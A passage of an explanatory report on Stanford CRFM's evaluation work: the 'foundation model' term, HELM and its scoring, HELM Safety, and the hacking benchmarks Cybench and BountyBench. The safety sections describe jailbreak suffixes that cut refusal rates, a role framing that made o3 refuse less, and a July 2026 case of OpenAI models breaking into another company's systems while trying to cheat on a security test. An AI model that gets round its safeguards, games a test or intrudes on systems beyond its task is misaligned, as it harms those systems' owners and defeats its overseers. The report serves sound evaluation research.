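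Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, worried that exaggerated claims for the models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. In Northeastern University's *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, she also objected to the idea of generality behind the term. According to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Bender had written a well-known critique of large language models with Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired as co-leader of its AI ethics team after a dispute over a paper on the subject. Some people feared a new name would separate the models from that earlier criticism.

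Bommasani and Liang replied in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They had chosen "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and can be shaky, and avoided "foundational" because it suggests basic principles. They considered "language model" too narrow for systems trained on images or proteins. They admitted that the new term might obscure earlier criticism, but argued that it also made the criticism more urgent, since flaws matter more in something that other systems rest on. They agreed with Malik that models need more connection to the world, and pointed to models trained on images and video. They said that attention to foundation models did not have to displace other research.

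The reply answers the complaint about the name fairly well, although "foundation" still makes the models sound more solid than the Stanford researchers believed they were. Later developments have weakened the critics' claims about capabilities. Marcus and Davis wrote that the models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, but developers have since connected them to calculators, databases and other tools. Malik's view that language models had succeeded only in narrow settings is also out of date. The complaint about reliability has held up better, as the recent failures on hospital images show.

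The critics' concern that foundation models would displace other research also had some basis. In 2022 Liang told Potts that all his attention was on foundation models. He still felt that they lacked something fundamental, because nobody could build them to be correct the way a logical system can be, but he thought they were the area of most progress and urgency. His group, one of the leading ones in certified robustness, had largely stopped working on that problem, though it remained unsolved.

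### The term in policy

Officials adopted the term despite these objections. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, for example, requested public comments on "dual use open foundation models", where "dual use" means having both beneficial and dangerous uses. Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* lists a response by Stanford researchers.

The concept probably appeals to policymakers because it separates a model from the products built on it. Liang observed in 2022 that a company selling a finished product is responsible for what the product does. Responsibility is less clear when one company sells access to a model and another builds a product on it. Having a name for the shared model lets lawmakers give its developer separate duties.

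The Stanford definition is too broad to serve as a legal threshold because it covers even BERT, which nobody regards as a security threat. A regulator has to add another test, such as dangerous capability or the amount of computing power used in training. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that the social effects of a particular product are easier to judge than those of a model with countless possible uses.

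### Why the group changed direction

Open Philanthropy's grant, the change in the field and Stanford's resources could each explain the move. The evidence is strongest for the change in the field. Liang gave GPT-3 as the reason in both interviews, and the timing fits, since the centre's community formed within about a year of the model's release. Researchers from many departments, most of whom had no connection to the safety grant, became interested at the same time. Liang was speaking in retrospect, though, and might have left out more ordinary reasons such as money. Comparing the group with similar ones that had no safety funding would be a better test. If those groups turned to foundation models just as quickly, the grant can't have mattered much.

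GPT-3 doesn't explain why Liang founded a centre, however, because Potts was also impressed by it and responded by doing his own research. Stanford's resources help explain the difference. HAI gave Liang senior allies, contacts across the university and an institution that could house the project, and the centre attracted corporate money. Budgets and computing records from 2021 would show how much this support mattered, as would the experience of researchers elsewhere who wanted a similar centre but couldn't create one.

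The case for the grant is weaker. It helped support some of the people who wrote the robustness and theory chapters, and its open agenda left Liang free to change subjects. But that agenda was to take up only a small part of his research time, so he could have explored foundation models without the funder's permission. The grant was also small for this kind of work. Tech Monitor's *Foundation models may be future of AI. They're also deeply flawed* puts the cost of developing GPT-3 at $12 million, about nine times the whole four-year grant.

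The case for the grant's influence would be stronger if notes from Open Philanthropy's six-monthly check-ins showed that its staff encouraged the move, or if financial records showed that the grant paid for early work on the centre. The renewal three months after the launch suggests that Open Philanthropy was content with Liang's direction, but it came too late to have caused the change. Liang would very probably have turned to foundation models without the grant. The grant may have had more effect on the expertise he brought to the work, since several of the researchers who joined him had spent the previous four years studying how models fail.

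## HELM and the comparison of language models

In 2022 it was hard to tell which language models were better, because developers picked their own tests and ran them in their own ways. According to Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), nobody was comparing the models on a unified standard. That November the centre released HELM, which put 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests with the same kind of prompt.

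Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, began by collecting existing test results. The average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests, or about three. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test in common in the papers that introduced them, so those results could not be used to compare the two. Several commercial models had no public results at all. The 17.9% depends partly on which tests the HELM researchers chose.

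Scores on the same test weren't always comparable. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some developers had trained their model specifically for the task, while others only gave it a few examples in a prompt. Differences in the wording and examples of a prompt could move a model's score on the same test from 30% to 80%. By rerunning the tests under one set of conditions, Liang and colleagues raised the average coverage of the core tests from 17.9% to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models account for the remaining 4%.

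### Tests and measures

Earlier test suites were mostly collections of existing datasets, each scored on accuracy. Liang and colleagues first listed what they would ideally measure, guided by the topics of AI research conferences, and then chose what they could afford to run. The list made it easier to see what HELM left out, such as conversation and languages other than English.

The researchers called each test a *scenario*, meaning a task applied to a kind of text in a particular language, such as answering questions about film scripts in English. The 16 core scenarios covered question answering, search, summarising, judging whether a review is positive, detecting toxic comments and sorting miscellaneous texts into categories. Another 26 covered narrower subjects such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation, for a total of 42. The researchers applied seven measures to the core scenarios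 wherever they could.

| Measure | How HELM computes it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers, or overlap with a reference answer |
| Calibration | Gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the worst result across altered versions of a question counts |
| Fairness | The same, with changes of dialect or of the race or gender of people mentioned |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's text mentions social groups or links them to stereotypes |
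| Toxicity | Share of the model's text that an automatic detector flags as toxic |
| Efficiency | Running time, and the energy and emissions of training where known |

HELM's core scenarios and measures give 112 combinations, of which the group could compute 98. Most of the other 14 make no sense, since a one-letter answer, for example, can't be toxic.

HELM drew on the group's earlier work. Calibration was on the list of topics Liang gave Open Philanthropy in 2017, and the toxic comments came from WILDS. But HELM left out the two kinds of robustness the group knew best. Liang and colleagues explained that testing for distribution shift requires information about a model's training data, and that deliberate attacks require too many queries to run at this scale. They instead tested how models handled mild changes to the input, such as typing errors.

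### One question from start to finish

One core scenario is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In one anatomy question, the model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. HELM's software builds a prompt from five solved questions followed by this one, with its options labelled A to D, and the model writes a single token (a word or part of a word). The answer is scored as correct if the model writes "D", for homeostasis. The software also records the probability the model assigned to its answer.

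HELM then tests the model on altered versions of the question. One might have different capitalization and misspell "following", and another might use features of African American English. The model gets credit for robustness only if it answers correctly despite every change of the relevant kind.

For the anatomy questions as a whole, Liang and colleagues give illustrative scores of 57.1% for accuracy, 55.1% for robustness, 52.4% for fairness and 0.221 for calibration error. To compute the calibration error, the software sorts the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

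$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\bigr|.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$ and $n$ is the total. A group with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.2. An overall error of 0.221 means confidence and accuracy differ by about 22 percentage points on average, but it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

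### What the first tests found

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on accuracy, robustness and fairness. An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters ranked in the top three on all of them, although it was a tenth the size of a competing model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, these two were the only ones trained to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues concluded that such training brings broad benefits. Two models are weak evidence for this, since they also differed from the others in their data and design.

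Accurate models were usually robust and fair too, but there were serious exceptions. On questions about stories, the Microsoft and NVIDIA model fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the text contained changes such as typing errors. Meta's OPT did even worse at detecting toxic comments. Its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people, and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mention white people. Guessing would account for part of this drop, because a model that guesses yes or no at random on three versions of a comment gets all three right only one time in eight, but it doesn't explain why the drop was so much larger for comments that mention Black people.

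More accurate models weren't reliably better calibrated. They were better calibrated on a test of elementary science but worse on HellaSwag. An engineer who wants a system to pass difficult cases to a person therefore has to check its calibration on the specific task.

The most worrying result on bias was that the three most accurate models on a test called BBQ were the only ones whose answers to its ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices. The other models' answers leaned against them. One such question asks who planted a bomb when the text says only that a Christian and a Muslim both fled, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Text-davinci-002 was right 89.5% of the time across the whole test, and the next two models scored 48.4% and 44.9%.

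Models rarely produced toxic text in ordinary tasks, but produced it much more often when the prompt was toxic. They also handled some dialects worse than others. OPT needed 40% more bits to encode a given amount of African American English than of white American English, which means it was worse at predicting African American English.

HELM's finding about prompts affects how far its other results can be trusted. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the software presented each possible answer separately, and 30.2% when it presented them together, as in a multiple-choice exam. The same model could therefore appear to be among the best or little better than guessing. The better format also differed from model to model, so using the same format for every model can still favour some of them.

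### Mean win rate

With so many scores, readers want to know which model won. Averaging the scores is simple, but they come in different units, and a point of accuracy is not clearly worth the same as a point on a translation scale. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, therefore ranked models by *mean win rate*, the fraction of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios:

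$$W(m) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on } s}{|M| - 1},$$

where $S$ is the set of scenarios and $M$ is the set of models.

A model's score depends on which other models are included, which is a flaw. Suppose A beats B on two tests out of three, and then C and D are added. They do worse than both A and B on those two tests, but on the third they do better than A and worse than B.

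| | Tests 1 and 2 | Test 3 | Mean win rate of A | Mean win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | A, B | B, A | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Four models | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | 0.67 | 0.78 |

A still beats every other model on the first two tests and none on the third, so its win rate stays at 0.67. B now beats two of the three other models on the first two tests and all three on the third, which gives $(2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78$. B overtakes A although neither model has answered any new questions. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models that beat a competitor on its weakest test. The measure also ignores margins, so a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by thirty points.

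Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a mean win rate is meaningful only relative to the set of models compared. Several later HELM leaderboards use the mean score instead, which solves this problem but again averages scores measured in different units. In a 2025 test of how models handle very long documents, Stanford CRFM averaged five scores. The best and worst models were only 0.066 apart on summarising novels, so that task could separate two models' averages by at most 0.013. The question-answering tests had much wider gaps and largely decided the ranking, in which the model with the best summaries came eighth out of 11.

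### From HELM Classic to HELM Capabilities

The Stanford group released HELM Lite in December 2023 and renamed the original benchmark HELM Classic. Lite added medicine, law and translation, but it was much simpler. It ran each test with one set of examples instead of three and dropped the search tests, which were very expensive. It also dropped the altered questions, because robustness and fairness scores had mostly followed accuracy. It no longer measured calibration, because many companies had stopped letting outsiders see their models' probabilities.

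These were sensible ways to save money, but they removed much of what made HELM holistic. The original researchers had argued that people should see accuracy alongside the other measures. Lite tested only capabilities and left safety to a separate benchmark. Dropping robustness because it usually follows accuracy hides the exceptions, such as the model that lost 34 points to minor changes in the text. The group didn't choose to lose calibration, and that loss shows how much outside testing depends on what companies disclose.

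HELM Capabilities is a later leaderboard for general abilities. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* also lists newer datasets in the framework, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, as well as versions for models that generate images, interpret images or process audio. MedHELM applies the framework to medical tasks and has its own paper and leaderboard.

A new leaderboard doesn't always add much information about which model is best. The rankings for long documents had a correlation of 0.90 with the rankings in HELM Capabilities, where 1 would mean an identical order. The individual scores were more useful. No model scored above 0.256 on a task that required it to find and copy out one item from a long conversation, such as the sixth riddle about cars.

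All of these versions entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Stanford CRFM had released an update to the software as recently as April 30 (*crfm-helm 0.5.16*, 2026). The leaderboards will get no new results, so HELM is mostly a historical record for anyone choosing a model in late 2026. The code and leaderboards remain public, and volunteers fix important bugs when they have time, but the existing tests may gradually stop working as companies retire models or change how outside software connects to them.

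### HELM Safety

In November 2024 the centre released HELM Safety, which tested 24 models on violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Researchers had already produced many safety tests, but developers seldom used the same ones. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and notes that developers of leading models had used only 12 of them. A later count in *SafetyPrompts* (2024) covered 144 datasets and found that testing practices were still highly idiosyncratic.

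HELM Safety combines five existing tests. BBQ was also in the first HELM. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 plainly dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb. Anthropic's red-team set contains conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers, and HarmBench adds requests that attackers have disguised. XSTest also checks for excessive caution. For example, a model should help a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a piece of software.

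Two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the answers on every test except BBQ, and HELM averages their grades. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it often refused to grade harmful text, and it completed only 72.8% of the gradings for one model that gave harmful answers. Both chosen judges were among the 24 models tested, so each graded its own answers. Averaging their grades reduces any bias towards their own answers but doesn't remove it.

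Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, but the most useful results for safety came from comparing scores on HarmBench requests with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreak adds a string of text that makes no sense to people but can get a model to comply. It lowered scores by 25.9% on average across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.981 to 0.879, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.633 to 0.281. HELM reused existing attacks instead of designing new ones for each model, so a determined attacker would probably lower the scores further.

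Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that HELM Safety can't be used to declare a model safe, because it covers too few risks in too little depth. The requests in SimpleSafetyTests are blunt, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B still agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send the user money.

The tests also show only whether a model refuses, not what it could do if it complied. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon gets the same credit whether or not it knows how, and a weak model loses points even for instructions that wouldn't work. None of the five tests gives a model tools and a long task, so they can't show whether it would deceive its operators or exceed its instructions while working. For AI safety, HELM is therefore most informative about misuse by ordinary users and about reliability, and provides very little evidence about loss of control. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark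 from Liang's group, does test models that take actions.

### Saturation, contamination and cost

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish them. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of this in HELM Safety from the start and called for harder tests, but Stanford NLP (2025) listed the same five tests for version 1.7.0 in May 2025. By the time the leaderboard covered 81 models, Stanford AIMS had marked two of the tests, *Anthropic Red Team* and *SimpleSafetyTests*, as saturated. High scores on these tests don't show that the safety problem is nearly solved, since the jailbreak results came from models that did well on plain requests.

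The training data may also have contained the test questions, and perhaps the answers. Kearns (2026) notes that researchers often treat a test result as if it were the ability itself, although this *contamination* and mistakes in the answer key can distort the result. Liang and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they knew little about contamination in the 30 models they tested. They published what evidence they had, but it is hard to do more without access to the training data.

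The long-document leaderboard used novels in which other researchers had changed the main characters' names. In one sample, the Ramsay family of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* becomes the Bronwyns. Changing the names prevents a model from just looking them up, but the lighthouse and the plot remain, so a model trained on the book could probably still recognise it.

Cost was a problem from the beginning. The first HELM needed 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees to companies and about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. Besides simplifying the tests, the centre responded in 2025 with adaptive testing, which chooses questions to suit each model. It uses the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $b$, then

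$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, and a 98% chance with one of difficulty −3. Asking the easy question is almost a waste of money, because the model will almost certainly get it right. The software therefore picks questions whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability, and updates the estimate after each answer.

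Stanford CRFM fitted this model to results from 183 language models on more than 78,000 questions. Given one right and one wrong answer from questions and language models held back from the fitting, it assigned the higher probability to the right answer 83% of the time. In a trial with Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive testing estimated its ability more accurately than the same number of random questions did. The method assumes that a single number can describe a language model's ability on a given test, so it could miss unusual strengths and weaknesses.

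Using fewer questions, chosen at random, makes scores less precise. The long-document tests had 100 questions each, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. On one of these tests, GPT-4.1 scored 88% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The group responded to complaints about prompts by using simple, general ones and publishing them all. HELM Lite was also strict about format, which helps explain why GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instructions less closely and could lose points for a right answer in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues defended the strictness by arguing that a program reading the answers needs the right format. That is a good reason if the user is building software, but the strictness makes the score a poor guide to what the model knows.

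According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, everyone had also stopped including solved examples in test prompts by early 2025. HELM's newer Arabic leaderboard omits them too, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from tests in the original format.

### Who used HELM and who paid for it

The clearest sign of influence outside Stanford is at MLCommons, an industry group that sets standards for testing AI. Its first AI safety benchmark ran on software inspired by HELM, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), and Liang's group helped develop safety tests there. The centre also presented HELM to policymakers in *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models*, a brief by Bommasani, Zhang and colleagues. Other researchers can reuse the published answers from HELM without paying to run the models again, as Stanford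 AIMS did with the safety results.

Companies with an interest in the results contributed some of the money and help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and AI21 provided free use of their models for HELM Lite, and Together AI paid for running the open models. The luxury goods company LVMH collaborated on the long-document leaderboard, with funding from a Stanford programme for industrial partners.

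The most awkward case is *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard that Stanford CRFM made with the company Arabic.AI. One of Arabic.AI's models came first. The leaderboard used established tests and all the answers are public, so outsiders can check the scoring. But it excluded any model whose step-by-step reasoning couldn't be switched off, which may have removed some strong competitors. The result would be more convincing if Arabic.AI had not helped to produce the leaderboard.

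The group built the first version of HELM during Open Philanthropy's broader 2021 grant, which may have paid for some of the researchers' time. The later $250,000 grant was more than six times the fees companies charged for the first round of tests, and it paid for an engineer, which academic projects often lack. A benchmark that tracks new models needs someone to add them, repair broken connections and check strange results, and this work rarely leads to a paper. But the grant did not secure the project's long-term future, and Stanford CRFM has moved HELM to maintenance mode. Its notice gives no reason for the move, but mentions that the maintainers no longer have time to support research collaborations.

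## Cybench and the testing of AI agents

HELM asks a model a question and scores the answer. With an agent, the program around the model runs the command the model chose, shows it the result and asks for another command, until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns.

Mistakes matter more in this setting. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Real agents notice some of their errors and try something else, which a test of single answers can't measure. The score also depends on the program, its tools and the number of turns it allows, so it measures the whole system, not just the model.

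Liang's cybersecurity grant came out of a call for proposals that Open Philanthropy issued in November 2023. One of the call's examples was identity theft, which a chatbot can advise on but a capable agent could carry out from start to finish. Open Philanthropy wanted tests built from tasks that resembled real work, including some so hard that an agent able to do them would have a large effect on the world. It would not fund tests like HELM Safety, which measure whether models refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know how well agents perform when they don't refuse.

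### Which tests Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy funded Cybench, the group's test of hacking skills. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges the funding, and Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* lists Cybench among the tests that the 2023 call paid for. The call distributed $25 million in total, about 12% of it to Liang's project.

Good Ventures dates the award to July 2024, but the Cybench paper came out in August with 27 authors and 40 finished tasks, so the team must have started well before the award date. The funder may have promised the money earlier. The award's timing better fits BountyBench, a second security test, which came out in May 2025 and also thanks Open Philanthropy.

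The group had earlier tested agents on machine learning research in *MLAgentBench* (2023). Its first version appeared on October 5, 2023, and the November call cited it as an example of an eligible project. The call can't have prompted the paper, but the paper may have influenced the call. Open Philanthropy's broader 2021 grant might have covered some of Liang's time on it, but it isn't named in any of the grants to Liang.

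Cybench is the most direct link between Open Philanthropy's grants and the group's evaluation of foundation models, because HELM already existed when Open Philanthropy funded it.

### Forty tasks from security competitions

Andy Zhang conceived Cybench and led the team while studying for a law degree and a computer science doctorate at Stanford. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes Cybench as a joint project of Liang's centre and the university's RegLab, which applies data science to law and policy. Dan Boneh, whose security research Open Philanthropy had supported earlier, was one of the faculty advisers.

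The tasks come from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses in systems the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Success means finding a secret string of text, the flag. Grading is easy because the agent either finds the right string or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, in six categories that included cryptography, web security and digital forensics. Earlier public tests had used competitions for school and university students.

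Cybench measures a task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times are more objective than the points that competition organisers assign to each task before anyone has tried it. The times are still a rough guide, because different teams enter different competitions and the fastest team can be much quicker than a typical expert.

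An agent that completes most of a task but misses the flag scores zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also wrote *subtasks*, a series of questions leading up to the flag, such as which file contains the weakness. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the one asking for the flag.

| Model | Flags found without help | Flags found with subtasks | Subtasks solved |
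|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

The best model found seven of the 40 flags without help. Most attempts succeeded on tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less, and every attempt failed on longer tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the largest share of the subtasks but found only four flags on its own, so it could often complete the steps of a task without being able to identify them itself.

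These numbers probably understate what the models could do, because the agent had only 15 turns per task and could see only its last three. Changing the program also changed the results. When each model had three attempts, a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o from 17.5% to 10%. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude's gain is one more solved task, but GPT-4o's drop is large enough to change the models' ranking.

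### From 17.5% to a perfect score

The US and UK AI safety institutes, government bodies that examine new models, soon used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cybench was the only open-source security benchmark in the institutes' pre-release tests. Anthropic also used it in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's published report on the model's abilities and risks. Cybench won first prize in a competition for safety benchmarks run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

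US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers of their o1 report not to treat the findings as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 25% on Princeton's leaderboard in early 2025, and TakeoverBench, a site that tracks such results, lists 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten trials.

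Part of the rise may not be real improvement. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, and different testers ran the models inside different programs. Anthropic also found that it had earlier marked some correct answers wrong. The competition organisers had published detailed solutions, so newer models may have seen them in training. But agents have improved just as visibly on newer tests, so memorised solutions can't be the main explanation.

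Anthropic now considers Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models, and is deciding whether to keep reporting results on similar tests. Zhang and colleagues meant the benchmark to stay relevant for years, but it lasted about 20 months. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a broader warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests built to be hard for years now saturate in months.

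A saturated test can mislead people who still use it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores were close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. This made the two models look similar, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Harder tests separate models that Cybench can't. On CyberGym, where agents reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

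Testers have also moved to simulated networks, where an agent has to link many steps. Mythos Preview completed one simulation that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed another that represented industrial equipment. The networks had no active defenders, so success doesn't show that a model could defeat a well-run security team. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of the UK institute's simulated attacks.

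The UK institute also tracks the duration of the longest security tasks that agents can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this duration was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend.

### BountyBench

Competition tasks are puzzles designed to have a solution, whereas for BountyBench the group used real software with real security flaws. Many companies pay *bug bounties*, rewards for outsiders who report such flaws. Zhang, Ji and colleagues set up 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw gives three tasks. The agent has to find a flaw without being told about it, exploit a flaw that has been described to it, or patch one.

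Grading is harder without a flag. To check that an agent has found a particular flaw, the software runs the agent's attack on the original system and on a repaired copy. If the attack works on the original and fails on the repaired copy, it must depend on the flaw that the repair removed. To grade an agent's patch, the software checks that a known attack now fails and that the rest of the system still works.

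The group tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per task. Four of them allow the most useful comparison, because they pair each of two models with each of two kinds of program.

| Agent | Finds flaws | Exploits flaws | Patches flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's coding program | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 in the group's own program | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's coding program | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
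| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the group's own program | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Testing o3 only in the simpler program would have badly underestimated its ability as a defender. The companies' programs have special tools for reading and editing code, which probably explains why they were so much better at patching. Refusals also affected the scores. o3 declined on safety grounds 14.1% of the time in OpenAI's program and 0.37% in the group's program, where the model was told that it was a security expert doing legitimate work.

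Zhang and colleagues used the rewards to value the agents' results in dollars. They report $69,508 worth of patches and $9,700 worth of discoveries, but these totals combine all eight agents, so the same flaw can be counted up to eight times. No single agent's total for either task reached half of the largest reward. A hint about the general type of flaw nearly doubled the value of the discoveries, to $18,705, which suggests that the agents' main difficulty was knowing what to look for.

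Testers can make BountyBench harder as agents improve by withholding the hints. Adding a new system or task can take tens of hours of manual work. Other groups now run similar tests. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which is unrelated to Cybench, also tests whether agents can find and patch flaws. The best agent scored 80% in November 2026.

Open Philanthropy's next large award for this kind of work went to UC Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* lists $3,390,000 over three years from June 2025 for a test covering every stage of a cyberattack. Dawn Song, who co-authored BountyBench, leads the project.

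### Agents that do machine learning research

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents do machine learning research, a skill that could speed up AI development. It gave agents 13 research tasks, such as making an image classifier more accurate. The agents could edit files, run experiments and read the results. The best one used Claude 3 Opus and succeeded 37.5% of the time on average.

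The scores behind that average range from 100% on some well-known older datasets to 0% on some recent competitions. Thirteen tasks are too few to show whether the models remembered published solutions to the old problems or the new problems were harder.

Other researchers reused the group's agent on more demanding work. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues ran it as one of three agents in *MLE-bench*, an OpenAI test with 75 machine learning competitions. The best system in *MLRC-Bench*, which requires new research methods, also used the agent, but closed only 9.3% of the gap between a basic solution and the top human entry. That system ran on a Gemini model from late 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

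### Publishing tests of dangerous skills

Developers can use a public test of hacking to train AI agents as well as to measure them. Because software can check each answer, a company could have an agent attempt the tasks thousands of times and reward it whenever it succeeds. Before the 2023 call, Open Philanthropy considered whether its benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI in this way, and decided that the benefits outweighed this risk.

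Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, wanted to avoid the *unilateralist's curse*, in which several people could take a risky step and the most optimistic one goes ahead. According to *My team at Open Philanthropy just launched two requests for proposals*, Cotra surveyed 47 experienced people who worked full time on existential risk from AI. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive about funding the work. This is evidence of support among people who take the danger seriously, but Cotra chose whom to ask, and more than a third didn't answer.

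Zhang and colleagues considered withholding Cybench's code, as some researchers had done with hacking agents, but decided to publish everything. They conceded that this might hasten the arrival of stronger agents, but argued that security professionals use similar tools to find weaknesses before attackers do, and that governments need evidence to regulate well. Because other groups had already released comparable agents and tests, the team expected little *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. The team also reports on the Cybench website that its own testing revealed no significant risks.

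That last reason was bound to stop applying as agents improved. Agents failed the longer tasks in 2024, but the code was still public when they could solve nearly all of them. The argument from marginal risk also gets easier to make each time someone uses it. The Cybench team pointed to earlier releases, and a year later the BountyBench team made the same argument by pointing to other published work. Together, these releases might add a lot of risk even if each one adds very little.

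Still, Cybench probably did little to help attackers directly, since the competition organisers had already published the tasks and solutions. BountyBench used flaws that were already public, and its patching tasks favour defenders. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make agents better at programming, and that work probably improved the agents' hacking far more than any public benchmark did.

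The warning's value is also in dispute. In a discussion below Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, one critic wrote that the results of tests like Cybench have no bearing on decisions. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that Cybench is a useful but imperfect proxy, and that companies' safety policies already draw on such results. The staff member agreed that tests would have to become harder before anyone could rely on them. Coefficient Giving likewise says Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, because it doesn't test whether an agent can discover the most serious unknown flaws.

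Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview offers some support to each side. Anthropic limited the model to selected partners because of its hacking skills, but its Cybench score can't have been the reason, since Opus 4.6 had the same perfect score. Anthropic based the decision on what the model did with real software. However, Cybench results had shown agents going from failing most of the tasks to solving almost all of them before Mythos Preview was announced. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to think the models were capable of it.

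Keeping some tasks private would preserve much of this warning and give developers less to train on. In its 2025 call for harder tests, Coefficient Giving recommends keeping a representative set of tasks unpublished, mainly so that models can't memorise them. It also invites work on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers.

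## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

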